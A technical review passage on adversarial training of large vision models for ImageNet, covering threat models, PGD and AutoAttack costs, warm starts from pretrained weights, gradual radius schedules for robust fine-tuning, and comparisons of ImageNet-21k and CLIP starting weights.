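# Pretrained weights and web-scale data in adversarial training of large vision models

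## Adversarial training on ImageNet and why it is expensive

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered image under its original label. The method dates from the mid-2010s, and for years researchers developed it mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, some runs collapse, and the 1.28 million training images appear to be too few. One remedy is to start from pretrained weights. Another is to train adversarially on up to a billion web images with a weak attack that needs little computation, then finish with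 a short stage that uses a stronger attack.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2024) reprints the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a barely visible change. Ordinary training gives essentially no protection. On RobustBench's public leaderboard of defences, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network scored 94.78% on unmodified test images and 0.00% under attack.

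Researchers define a "small" perturbation by choosing a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and a radius, which is the largest size they allow. Together, the norm and radius make up a threat model. An ImageNet classifier usually takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one of these numbers. At the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, an attacker may shift every colour value by up to four steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a usual radius of 2, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, with a usual radius of 75.

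The l2 and l1 limits allow concentrated changes that the l-infinity limit forbids. For example, an l1 limit of 75 allows 25 pixels to change from black to white. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, train only against l-infinity perturbations and use l2 and l1 perturbations to test robustness to attacks not seen in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, do the same.

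Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. High robust accuracy is evidence that a model's predictions are stable close to natural photographs, but much weaker evidence about anything further away. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the images aimed at a given classifier, its answer matched an individual person's about half the time, which is chance, while the majority answer of the other participants matched that person's at least 85% of the time.

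### The min-max objective

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone now uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $x_i$ is an image in it and $y_i$ is that image's correct label. The network $f$ has weights $\theta$. The perturbation $\delta$ contains one change for each colour value, and its norm $\|\delta\|_p$ may not exceed the radius $\epsilon_p$, where $p$ specifies the norm. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it is large when the network confidently predicts a wrong label.

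For fixed weights, the inner maximization in the formula finds the allowed perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training is the special case where the radius is zero and there is no inner problem to solve. When the radius is positive, every change to the weights makes the earlier perturbations out of date, so the attack has to be run again.

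### What one attack costs

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (on this problem it climbs the loss, despite the name). For the l-infinity norm, one step is

$$x'_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x'_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_t}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'_t),y))\big)$$

The attack starts from the image plus a little random noise. A forward pass runs the current version $x'_t$ through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient $\nabla$, whose signs show whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only these signs and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. An l-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so there is no reason to move the less important ones by less. Finally, the projection,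 Proj, moves any value that has left the allowed range back into it.

Wang and colleagues' recipe uses a radius of 4 and a step size of 4 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. If a colour value is 100 and the random start moves it to 102, a step with a positive gradient raises it to 106, and the projection cuts it back to 104. If the gradient at the new image is negative, the next step lowers the value to 100. Each step updates all 150,528 values in this way at once. PGD-k means k such steps, and the older fast gradient sign method takes a single step the size of the full radius.

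Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the whole network, as *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) notes. After k steps, updating the weights on the finished adversarial example requires another. An image therefore takes about k+1 forward-backward passes, where ordinary training takes one. Published budgets fit this count. Singh and colleagues equate 50 epochs (passes through the training set) of two-step training with 75 epochs of one-step and 37.5 of three-step training, all of which come to 150 forward-backward passes per image. In Wang and colleagues' ablation of the attack used in the first stage of training, one, two and three steps take 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 units of compute, which matches the 2:3:4 ratio given by k+1.

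Training for 300 epochs on ImageNet processes 384 million images, counting repeats. With PGD-3, that takes about 1.5 billion forward-backward passes. Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much compute as ordinary training. ImageNet projects stay near the bottom of that range because they use weak attacks, normally with one to three steps. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) point out in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* that the final robustness therefore depends on how strong an adversarial example a few steps can produce.

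Extra attack steps bring modest gains, at least in the cases that Singh and colleagues measured with an adaptive variant of PGD. Going from one step to two raised the robust accuracy of a small convolutional network from 46.4% to 47.5% but took 50% more compute. In a longer run, a third step added 0.7 points for that network and 0.14 points for a larger one. There is therefore room to save compute on the attack, as long as it keeps at least one step.

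Adversarial training on ImageNet has drawbacks beyond its hardware requirements. Singh and colleagues describe it as an optimisation problem in which runs can fail completely, and their own attempt to train a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) from random weights with heavy data augmentation failed. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a large ConvNeXt correctly classifies 84.3% of the ImageNet validation images after ordinary training on ImageNet-1k and 78.1% after adversarial training.

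These difficulties help explain why fewer robust models exist for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the leaderboard's l-infinity category and 30 for ImageNet. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still described the step from small datasets to ImageNet as challenging.

### Vision transformers and their sizes

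The computation needed for a single pass depends on the network, and the largest robust models are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens. A stack of identical layers then processes the tokens, and each layer uses an operation called attention to update every token with information from all the others. Smaller images need less computation because they give fewer tokens. A 112 by 112 pixel image gives only 49, and Wang and colleagues put the compute at a quarter of that for the larger image.

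In a name like ViT-B/16, the letter gives the model size (here, base) and the number gives the patch width in pixels. ViT-S has about 22 million parameters (adjustable weights), ViT-B 87 million, ViT-L roughly 300 million, ViT-H roughly 630 million and ViT-g about one billion. Wang and colleagues list their ViT-H/14 at 304 million, which is probably a slip, since that is the usual figure for ViT-L. One forward pass takes 4.6 billion arithmetic operations for ViT-S and 17.6 billion for ViT-B, and adversarial training multiplies either figure by the same factor of k+1.

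Two competing architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, recur in the comparisons. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and ConvNeXt comes in a similar range of sizes. Before the billion-parameter runs, the largest robust ImageNet models of either architecture had about 200 million parameters.

### AutoAttack, and which images it runs on

A defence can look strong merely because the attack was weak, or because the network's gradients have become uninformative. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to make such mistakes harder. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every one:

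- PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that does not change when a network merely scales up its output scores;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

The late-2020 CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench includes four published defences whose models classified 89% to 94% of clean images correctly, but at most 1.35% of images under AutoAttack.

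AutoAttack is slow, so researchers often use PGD-20 for quick checks. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use PGD-20 for their ablations and AutoAttack for their final comparison. The two attacks give different scores, and the gap varies from model to model. Reznik and colleagues ran AutoAttack and PGD-100, normally a stricter test than PGD-20, on the same images for 17 robust models. The PGD-100 scores were 1.1 to 6.0 points higher for every model, but the ranking of the models barely changed. PGD-20 is therefore adequate for choosing between variants within one study, but unreliable for comparing a result from one study with a record from another.

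The choice of test images also matters. RobustBench evaluates ImageNet models on a fixed subset of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Liu and colleagues instead drew 1,000 validation images at random, and their best model, Swin-L, reached 62.3% on them under AutoAttack. The same model scores 59.6% in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which uses the 5,000-image subset. Three other models from the same group also score lower in that comparison.

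| Model trained by Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack, 1,000 random images | AutoAttack, 5,000-image subset |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Swin-B | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.8% | 55.8% |

Both Swin-L figures, 62.3% on 1,000 images and 59.6% on 5,000, are correct. Reznik and colleagues repeated the 1,000-image test and confirmed its result. The gap is most likely because the 1,000 images are slightly easy, as Swin-L's clean accuracy is 79.7% on them and 78.7% on the full validation set. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so chance in choosing the images could explain a gap of this size. For a newer model tested on the 5,000 images, the figure to compare with is 59.6%, since using 62.3% would understate the progress by 2.7 points.

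### The training data, and CLIP

Four datasets supply nearly all the training images. The counts below follow Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | one of 1,000 classes, curated |
| ImageNet-21k | about 13 million | one of about 19,000 classes, curated |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | caption from the web |
| DataComp-1B | about 1.3 billion | caption from the web |

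ImageNet-21k contains ImageNet-1k. Liu and colleagues put it at 14 million images and 21,000 classes, and the difference from other published counts probably comes from different releases. LAION-400M has had only light automatic filtering. DataComp-1B was filtered more heavily, from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and gives better results in ordinary training on captions.

The usual way to learn from captions rather than class labels is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder, often a ViT, and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. The model can then classify images without further training by encoding a short description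 of each class and picking the one whose vector is nearest to the image's. In robust training, CLIP's image encoder can supply starting weights, and its text encoder can supply the targets that web images otherwise lack.

"Pre-training" means two things in this literature. Clean pre-training is ordinary training, without attacks, that supplies the starting weights for adversarial training. It takes one pass per image, and often no new compute because the weights are already published. Liu and colleagues start from clean pre-trained models, including some trained on ImageNet-21k, and state that they do no adversarial pre-training. Adversarial pre-training is a long first stage of training that uses adversarial examples, so it also requires computing an attack on every image. AdvXL, Wang and colleagues' two-stage method, does this on web-scale data. Adversarial fine-tuning, a shorter stage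 of adversarial training that starts from trained weights, can follow either kind of pre-training. Wang and colleagues leave clean pre-training out of their compute totals, which therefore understate the compute used for models that start from such weights.

### Why robustness should need more data

The idea that adversarial training needs more images began with a theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The theorem concerns a toy problem with two classes, in which each "image" is a point with $d$ coordinates. The points of one class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around a centre, and the points of the other form one around the mirror image of that centre. Each coordinate of the centre is about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate is much larger, a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. Each coordinate therefore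 carries almost no information about the class, although all of them together carry a great deal.

One labelled example is enough to learn this task well. The classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, as a weight vector, and classifies a new point by the sign of its weighted sum. The weak signal adds up over the coordinates to about $d$, and the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker who may shift every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can make all the shifts push the same way, which lowers the weighted sum by $\epsilon$ times the total absolute size of the weights. With one example, those weights are mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$, so the damage is of order $\epsilon d^{5/4}$, which is much larger than the signal when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so bringing the damage below the signal takes about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples.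 Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs this many examples on this problem, up to a logarithmic factor.

The number of examples thus grows with the number of coordinates, whereas ordinary learning needs only one example. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, which would mean seven times as many examples at a fixed $\epsilon$. Photographs don't follow the theorem's Gaussian model, however, so this formula should not be used to estimate a dataset size. Schmidt and colleagues also gave a second toy problem, with coordinates that take only two values, in which a simple non-linear classifier removes the need for extra data. The theorem gives a reason to expect more data to help, but experiments are needed to determine how much it helps on real images.

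The bound is on the number of labelled examples, and labels are the expensive part. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that unlabelled examples can close the gap in the same Gaussian problem. In practice, they train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then run robust training on both sets together. For CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection of thumbnails. Their model has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, at the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. The best entry there from 2019 or earlier without extra data has 53.08%, with a larger network. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, from the same conference, proposed a similar idea, and its model has 56.03%.

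Carmon and colleagues used half a million images, ten times as many as in CIFAR-10's labelled training set. The same ratio for ImageNet-1k would require about 13 million photographs, and PGD-3 training needs four forward-backward passes on each image in every epoch.

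## Starting from an ordinary ImageNet classifier

The simplest remedy is a warm start, in which adversarial training begins from the published weights of an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier rather than from random ones. The training images, the attack and the min-max objective stay the same, and every weight can still change. Singh and colleagues say they aim to make better use of ImageNet-1k rather than enlarge it.

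An ordinary ImageNet classifier has almost no robustness, but adversarial training that begins from its weights starts with a low loss on clean images. A network with random weights has to learn 1,000 classes while the attack is altering every image. Singh and colleagues argue that a low clean loss at the start helps considerably in the early stages of adversarial training, when many runs fail.

### Collapse and underfitting from random weights

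Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, adversarially trained DeiT-S, a ViT-S with its own recipe for ordinary training. That recipe relies on heavy data augmentation: RandAugment distorts colours and shapes, Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. When the attack was added to these augmented images, they became too hard for the network to learn, and training failed. Without the heavy augmentation, the network overfitted. Bai and colleagues then increased the intensity of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, and their DeiT-S reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

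ConvNeXt-T failed in the same way in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. With heavy augmentation and random starting weights, its accuracy on clean images was 0.08%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Raising the attack radius slowly at the start did not help. With light augmentation and a stronger penalty on large weights, the same network reached 44.4% robust accuracy.

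Small details of the set-up seem to determine whether a run collapses. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the heavy recipe that had failed for Bai and colleagues, and the model reached 32.7%. They suspect that their run succeeded because they warmed up the learning rate over ten epochs instead of five.

A training run that doesn't collapse can still learn too little. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 for 40 epochs. Starting from random weights, the model correctly classified only about 30% of its training images under attack. Starting from ordinary ImageNet weights raised AutoAttack accuracy on the test images by about 16 points, and ImageNet-21k weights did no better than ImageNet-1k weights. Part of that gain probably comes from what the network had already learned from ImageNet's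 much larger set of photographs. When the adversarial training also uses ImageNet-1k, starting from ImageNet-1k weights adds no images, so the gain should be smaller.

Pretrained weights alone do not prevent collapse. Mo and colleagues started ViT-B and DeiT-S from pretrained weights, yet both models stayed at chance level, 10%, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The gradients exploded at the start of training. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set length, fixed this and raised ViT-B to 48.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on Imagenette.

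### The gain on ImageNet itself

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of the warm start on ImageNet with three small architectures of 22 to 29 million parameters: ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S, and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has a ViT's layout but uses convolutions instead of attention. They tested each with its usual step of cutting the image into patches, and with a convolutional stem, which replaces that step with a few convolutional layers.

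Singh and colleagues adversarially trained each network twice, once from random weights and once from an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier. Both runs lasted 50 epochs at a radius of 4/255, with random crops as the only augmentation. The training attack was two steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. They then added heavy augmentation to the run that started from the classifier, and finally extended it from 50 to 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images.

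| Architecture | Random weights | Pretrained weights | + heavy augmentation | + 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, conv. stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, conv. stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

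Changing only the starting weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.7 points, far smaller than any of the gains.

The plain transformers gained 7.3 points without the stem and 9.9 with it, while ConvNeXt-T gained about 4.5. A ConvNeXt processes the image in stages of decreasing resolution, and its convolutions combine neighbouring pixels, so some information about image structure is built into its design. A ViT has to learn from data which patches belong together. Fifty epochs of adversarial training from random weights are apparently too few to learn this, whereas a ViT that starts from an ordinary classifier has already learned it.

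Attention is probably not the reason for the larger gains, because isotropic ConvNeXt-S has no attention layers and gained 7.2 points, almost exactly as much as ViT-S. Both models first divide the image into coarse 16 by 16 pixel patches, then process them through a stack of identical blocks at one resolution. Singh and colleagues attribute the larger gains to such networks being harder to train.

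Two features of the set-up may inflate the gain. Nobody had published ordinary weights for the versions with a convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues attached a randomly initialized stem to published weights and trained the whole network normally for another 100 epochs. This extra training could account for some of the difference between 7.3 and 9.9 points for ViT-S. All the starting classifiers had also been trained on heavily augmented images, while the networks that started from random weights were trained only on crops. The warm start therefore carried over some of the benefit of heavy augmentation before the adversarial runs used any.

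### Heavy augmentation and longer training

The warm start also helps indirectly, by making heavy augmentation usable. Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, but from pretrained weights they could use it from the first epoch. For ConvNeXt-T, the augmentation added 4.9 points to the 4.5 that came directly from the better starting point, so it accounted for about half of the total improvement over 50 epochs.

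Heavy augmentation did not help the networks with a uniform layout in 50 epochs, with changes between −0.4 and +0.3 points. Extending training to 300 epochs added 3.8 to 5.7 points for these networks and about 2 for the ConvNeXts. By contrast, Mo and colleagues saw no improvement when they doubled training from 40 to 80 epochs on small datasets. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and heavy augmentation varies them further, so a network can probably train on them for longer before it overfits.

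If longer training helps this much, it might also replace the warm start. Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights for 110 epochs with one attack step, which takes 220 forward-backward passes per image, compared with 150 for the 50-epoch runs. Their DeiT-S reached 37.9%, close to the 39.1% of the warm-started ViT-S with crops only. Their ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4%, between the warm-started ConvNeXt-T's 41.6% with crops only and 46.5% with heavy augmentation. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different augmentations and weight penalties, but it suggests that a somewhat longer run with a well-tuned recipe can recover most of the direct gain.

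The warm start compares less favourably once the ordinary training behind its starting weights is counted. Mo and colleagues say that Swin is normally trained on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs. At that length, a warm-started network has already had about 300 ordinary passes per image before its 150 adversarial ones. Singh and colleagues don't count the ordinary passes when they say their training takes less compute than that of Debenedetti and colleagues.

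The one long run to compare at a larger size is a ViT-B that Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, evidently without a warm start. It reached 53.5%, according to Singh and colleagues. Their own warm-started ViT-B reached 54.7% after 250 epochs, but it also had a convolutional stem. In their 50-epoch runs, the stem alone lifted ViT-B from 50.0% to 52.6%, so it could account for the whole 1.2-point lead.

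Singh and colleagues' ablation adds each change on top of the previous one, and it does not include a 300-epoch run from random weights with the same network, attack and augmentation as one of their warm-started runs. There is good evidence that a warm start makes adversarial training faster and more stable, and that it gives much better results in 50 epochs, but it is unknown whether it gives a better model after 300 epochs.

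### From 4/255 to 8/255

The starting weights can also come from a model already robust at a smaller radius. To get models for 8/255, Singh and colleagues took networks they had trained at 4/255 and continued adversarial training at the larger radius for 25 epochs, with a tenth of the earlier peak learning rate. They reasoned that such a model already resists many attacks at 8/255, so its weights should need only small changes.

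| Model | Training for 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | from scratch | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S | from scratch | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| XCiT-L | from scratch | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ViT-S, conv. stem | 25-epoch fine-tuning | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | 25-epoch fine-tuning | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 25-epoch fine-tuning | 71.7% | 33.2% |

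Debenedetti and colleagues trained the two XCiT models, which are vision transformers with a modified form of attention, at 8/255 for 110 epochs. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B beats the larger XCiT-L by 4.5 points. Its 50 epochs at 4/255 and 25 at 8/255 take only 225 passes per image, whereas 110 epochs with the same two-step attack would take 330.

It is less clear how much of the 33.2% is due to fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues also trained a ConvNeXt-B with the same stem at 4/255 for 250 epochs. Without fine-tuning, it scored 30.4% at 8/255, more than XCiT-L, which trained at the larger radius throughout. The 25 epochs of fine-tuning started from the weaker 50-epoch model, so they probably added more than the 2.8-point difference between the two scores, but they also lowered that model's clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.7%. The comparison lacks a ConvNeXt-B trained at 8/255 from the beginning,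 which would show how well fine-tuning replaces full training at that radius.

### Why fine-tuning can fail on a new task

In all these ImageNet runs, the network had already been trained on the classes before adversarial training began, but often the classes are new. For example, a practitioner may want a robust classifier for aircraft types and have only an ordinary ImageNet model and a small labelled dataset. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) studied this case and found that the usual method often fails.

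One study fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained networks on five small datasets: bird species, dog breeds, car models, aircraft variants, and Caltech256, a set of varied everyday objects. Each network received a new, random final layer for the new classes, and then all its weights were adversarially trained for 50 epochs with seven attack steps. The perturbation radius stayed at its target value throughout. Swin-B, a strong ImageNet model, ended with 7.7% clean accuracy on aircraft at a radius of 4/255. On Caltech256 it reached 80.0% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy, so the outcome depends heavily on the task. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy fell by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

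The training curves show a likely reason. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning at a radius of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on cars and past epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were correlated with lower final accuracy (absolute correlation above 0.9). Ngnawé and colleagues infer that a late start leaves too few epochs to learn the task. Their learning rate also falls towards zero over the 50 epochs, so the remaining updates are small.

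The cause of the delay is harder to establish. Near ordinary pretrained weights, weight changes that lower the clean loss seem to raise the adversarial loss. When Swin-B learned the cars dataset without attacks, its clean loss fell quickly and its adversarial loss rose. When it trained at the full radius from the start, neither loss fell much for about 20 epochs. The attack disrupted the pretrained features at every step, so the network could not yet use them to tell the cars apart. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause of failure.

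### Raising the radius gradually

Their remedy is to let the network learn the task first and to introduce the attack slowly. For a target radius $\epsilon_g$, the training radius at epoch $t$ is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\epsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$ for a 50-epoch run. With a target radius of 4/255, training is ordinary up to epoch 12. The radius then rises, reaching 1.6/255 at epoch 22, and stays at the full 4/255 for the last 13 epochs. They chose both values based on the Swin-B runs on aircraft and similar measurements, then kept them for every network and dataset. The schedule can also save compute, because a radius of zero needs no attack. With seven attack steps, skipping the attack for 12 epochs reduces the passes per image from 400 to 316.

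The next table shows accuracy at 4/255, averaged over the five datasets. Robust accuracy is measured with ten steps of APGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. When Ngnawé and colleagues ran both attacks on a scheduled model, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack by about one point or less.

| Starting network | Fixed radius: clean | Fixed radius: robust | Gradual radius: clean | Gradual radius: robust |
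|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.3% | 17.0% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| ViT-B | 37.3% | 16.9% | 71.0% | 22.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.4% | 32.1% | 79.8% | 39.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.1% | 37.6% | 84.1% | 45.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 12.7% | 5.7% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 24.1% | 14.4% | 80.7% | 49.1% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, but the fixed radius gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of them, mostly on Caltech256 and dogs, where it had not failed. On dogs, the schedule raised Swin-B's clean accuracy from 61.9% to 72.7% but lowered its robust accuracy from 26.9% to 24.3%. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge by the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target, and on that measure the schedule does better in all 30 cases. Someone who cares only about attacks at the full radius would sometimes choose the fixed radius. At 8/255, the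 fixed radius fails on most tasks, and the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in at least 27 of the 30 cases.

The length of the ramp in attack radius matters most. In trials with Swin-B on cars, raising the radius from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gave 48.6% robust accuracy, compared with 43.2% for the standard setting and 40.3% for a steady rise over all 50 epochs. Switching abruptly from no attack to the full 4/255 at epoch 12 left clean accuracy at 1.9%. Drawing the radius at random in each epoch did not work well either, since large radii then occur early. Individual figures are noisy, however. For the fixed radius of 8/255 on cars, Ngnawé and colleagues report 13.2% clean accuracy in one place and 6.5% in another.

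The collapse after a sudden switch is surprising, because a warm start on ImageNet is also a sudden switch. Singh and colleagues go directly from ordinary weights to attacks at 4/255, and their runs succeed. One difference is that they restart the learning rate and raise it over ten epochs, while the switch on cars came in the middle of a single schedule. ImageNet also provides far more images per epoch, and the starting network was already trained on its classes.

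A further test by Ngnawé and colleagues supports the last explanation. They fine-tuned Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B on Imagenette, whose ten classes both networks had learned in pre-training. The fixed radius of 4/255 worked about as well as the schedule. Swin-B reached 85.1% robust accuracy with the fixed radius and 85.5% with the schedule, while ConvNeXt-B reached 88.4% and 88.2%. Imagenette is also an easy dataset, so the test cannot separate the effect of familiar classes from the effect of an easy task.

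Gradually increasing the perturbation radius during training may add little robustness on ImageNet-1k. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a ten-epoch ramp raised the robust accuracy of an XCiT-S trained from random weights by 0.7 points, to 29.4%. A 20-epoch ramp added 4.4 points for a much smaller network on a 100-class subset. Neither they nor Singh and colleagues tried a ramp on the full dataset starting from ordinary pretrained weights.

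On new tasks, starting from weights that were already robust usually gave higher robust accuracy than starting from ordinary weights with the schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the experiment on aircraft, cars and Caltech256 with robust ImageNet models that Liu and colleagues had released. A robust Swin-B, fine-tuned on aircraft at a fixed radius of 4/255, reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy. The ordinary Swin-B with the schedule reached 73.8% clean accuracy but only 32.0% robust accuracy. Applying the schedule to the robust Swin-B lowered its robust accuracy to 49.9%, presumably because the 12 epochs without attacks undid some of its initial robustness. On cars at 4/255, however, the ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt-B with the schedule reached 74.1% robust accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt-B at a fixed radius, and CLIP ViT-B reached 58.6%, compared with 49.3% for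 the robust ViT-B.

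## Whether ImageNet-21k, self-supervised or CLIP weights are a better start

If an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier is a good starting point for adversarial training, a network trained on more images might be a better one. Larger pre-training sets clearly help with non-adversarial changes in the input. Liu and colleagues tested classifiers on ten image sets, including sketches, odd viewpoints and blurred or noisy photographs. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the average score of an ordinary ViT-L from 35.4% to 57.4%.

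Resistance to attacks is less predictable. Without adversarial training, the 21k weights made ViT classifiers more resistant to AutoAttack and Swin classifiers less resistant, and all of them were far less robust than adversarially trained models. Better clean weights could still lead to a more robust model after adversarial training, and two groups tested this on ImageNet.

| Network | Usual start | Alternative start | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
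|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | 46.5% → 46.7% | 71.0% → 71.6% |
| ViT-B, 50 epochs | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | 50.0% → 49.6% | 73.3% → 73.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | 48.6% → 48.3% | 72.4% → 72.2% |
| Swin-B | random | ImageNet-21k | 57.3% → 57.4% | 76.6% → 77.5% |
| Swin-B | random | SimMIM | 57.3% → 55.9% | 76.6% → 77.2% |
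| ViT-B | random | CLIP | 49.7% → 42.8% | 74.7% → 69.0% |

The first three rows come from Singh and colleagues, who used RobustBench's 5,000 images, and the last three from Liu and colleagues, who used 1,000. All robust accuracies are under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### ImageNet-21k weights

Singh and colleagues compared published weights from networks trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, both without attacks, with weights from ImageNet-1k alone. With the ImageNet-21k weights, robust accuracy changed by +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3 points across the three runs, differences small enough to be chance. Clean accuracy rose in the two 50-epoch runs. For the 300-epoch run, the paper reports a gain of 0.2 points, but its main table gives a baseline of 72.4%, so the change was apparently a loss of 0.2 points.

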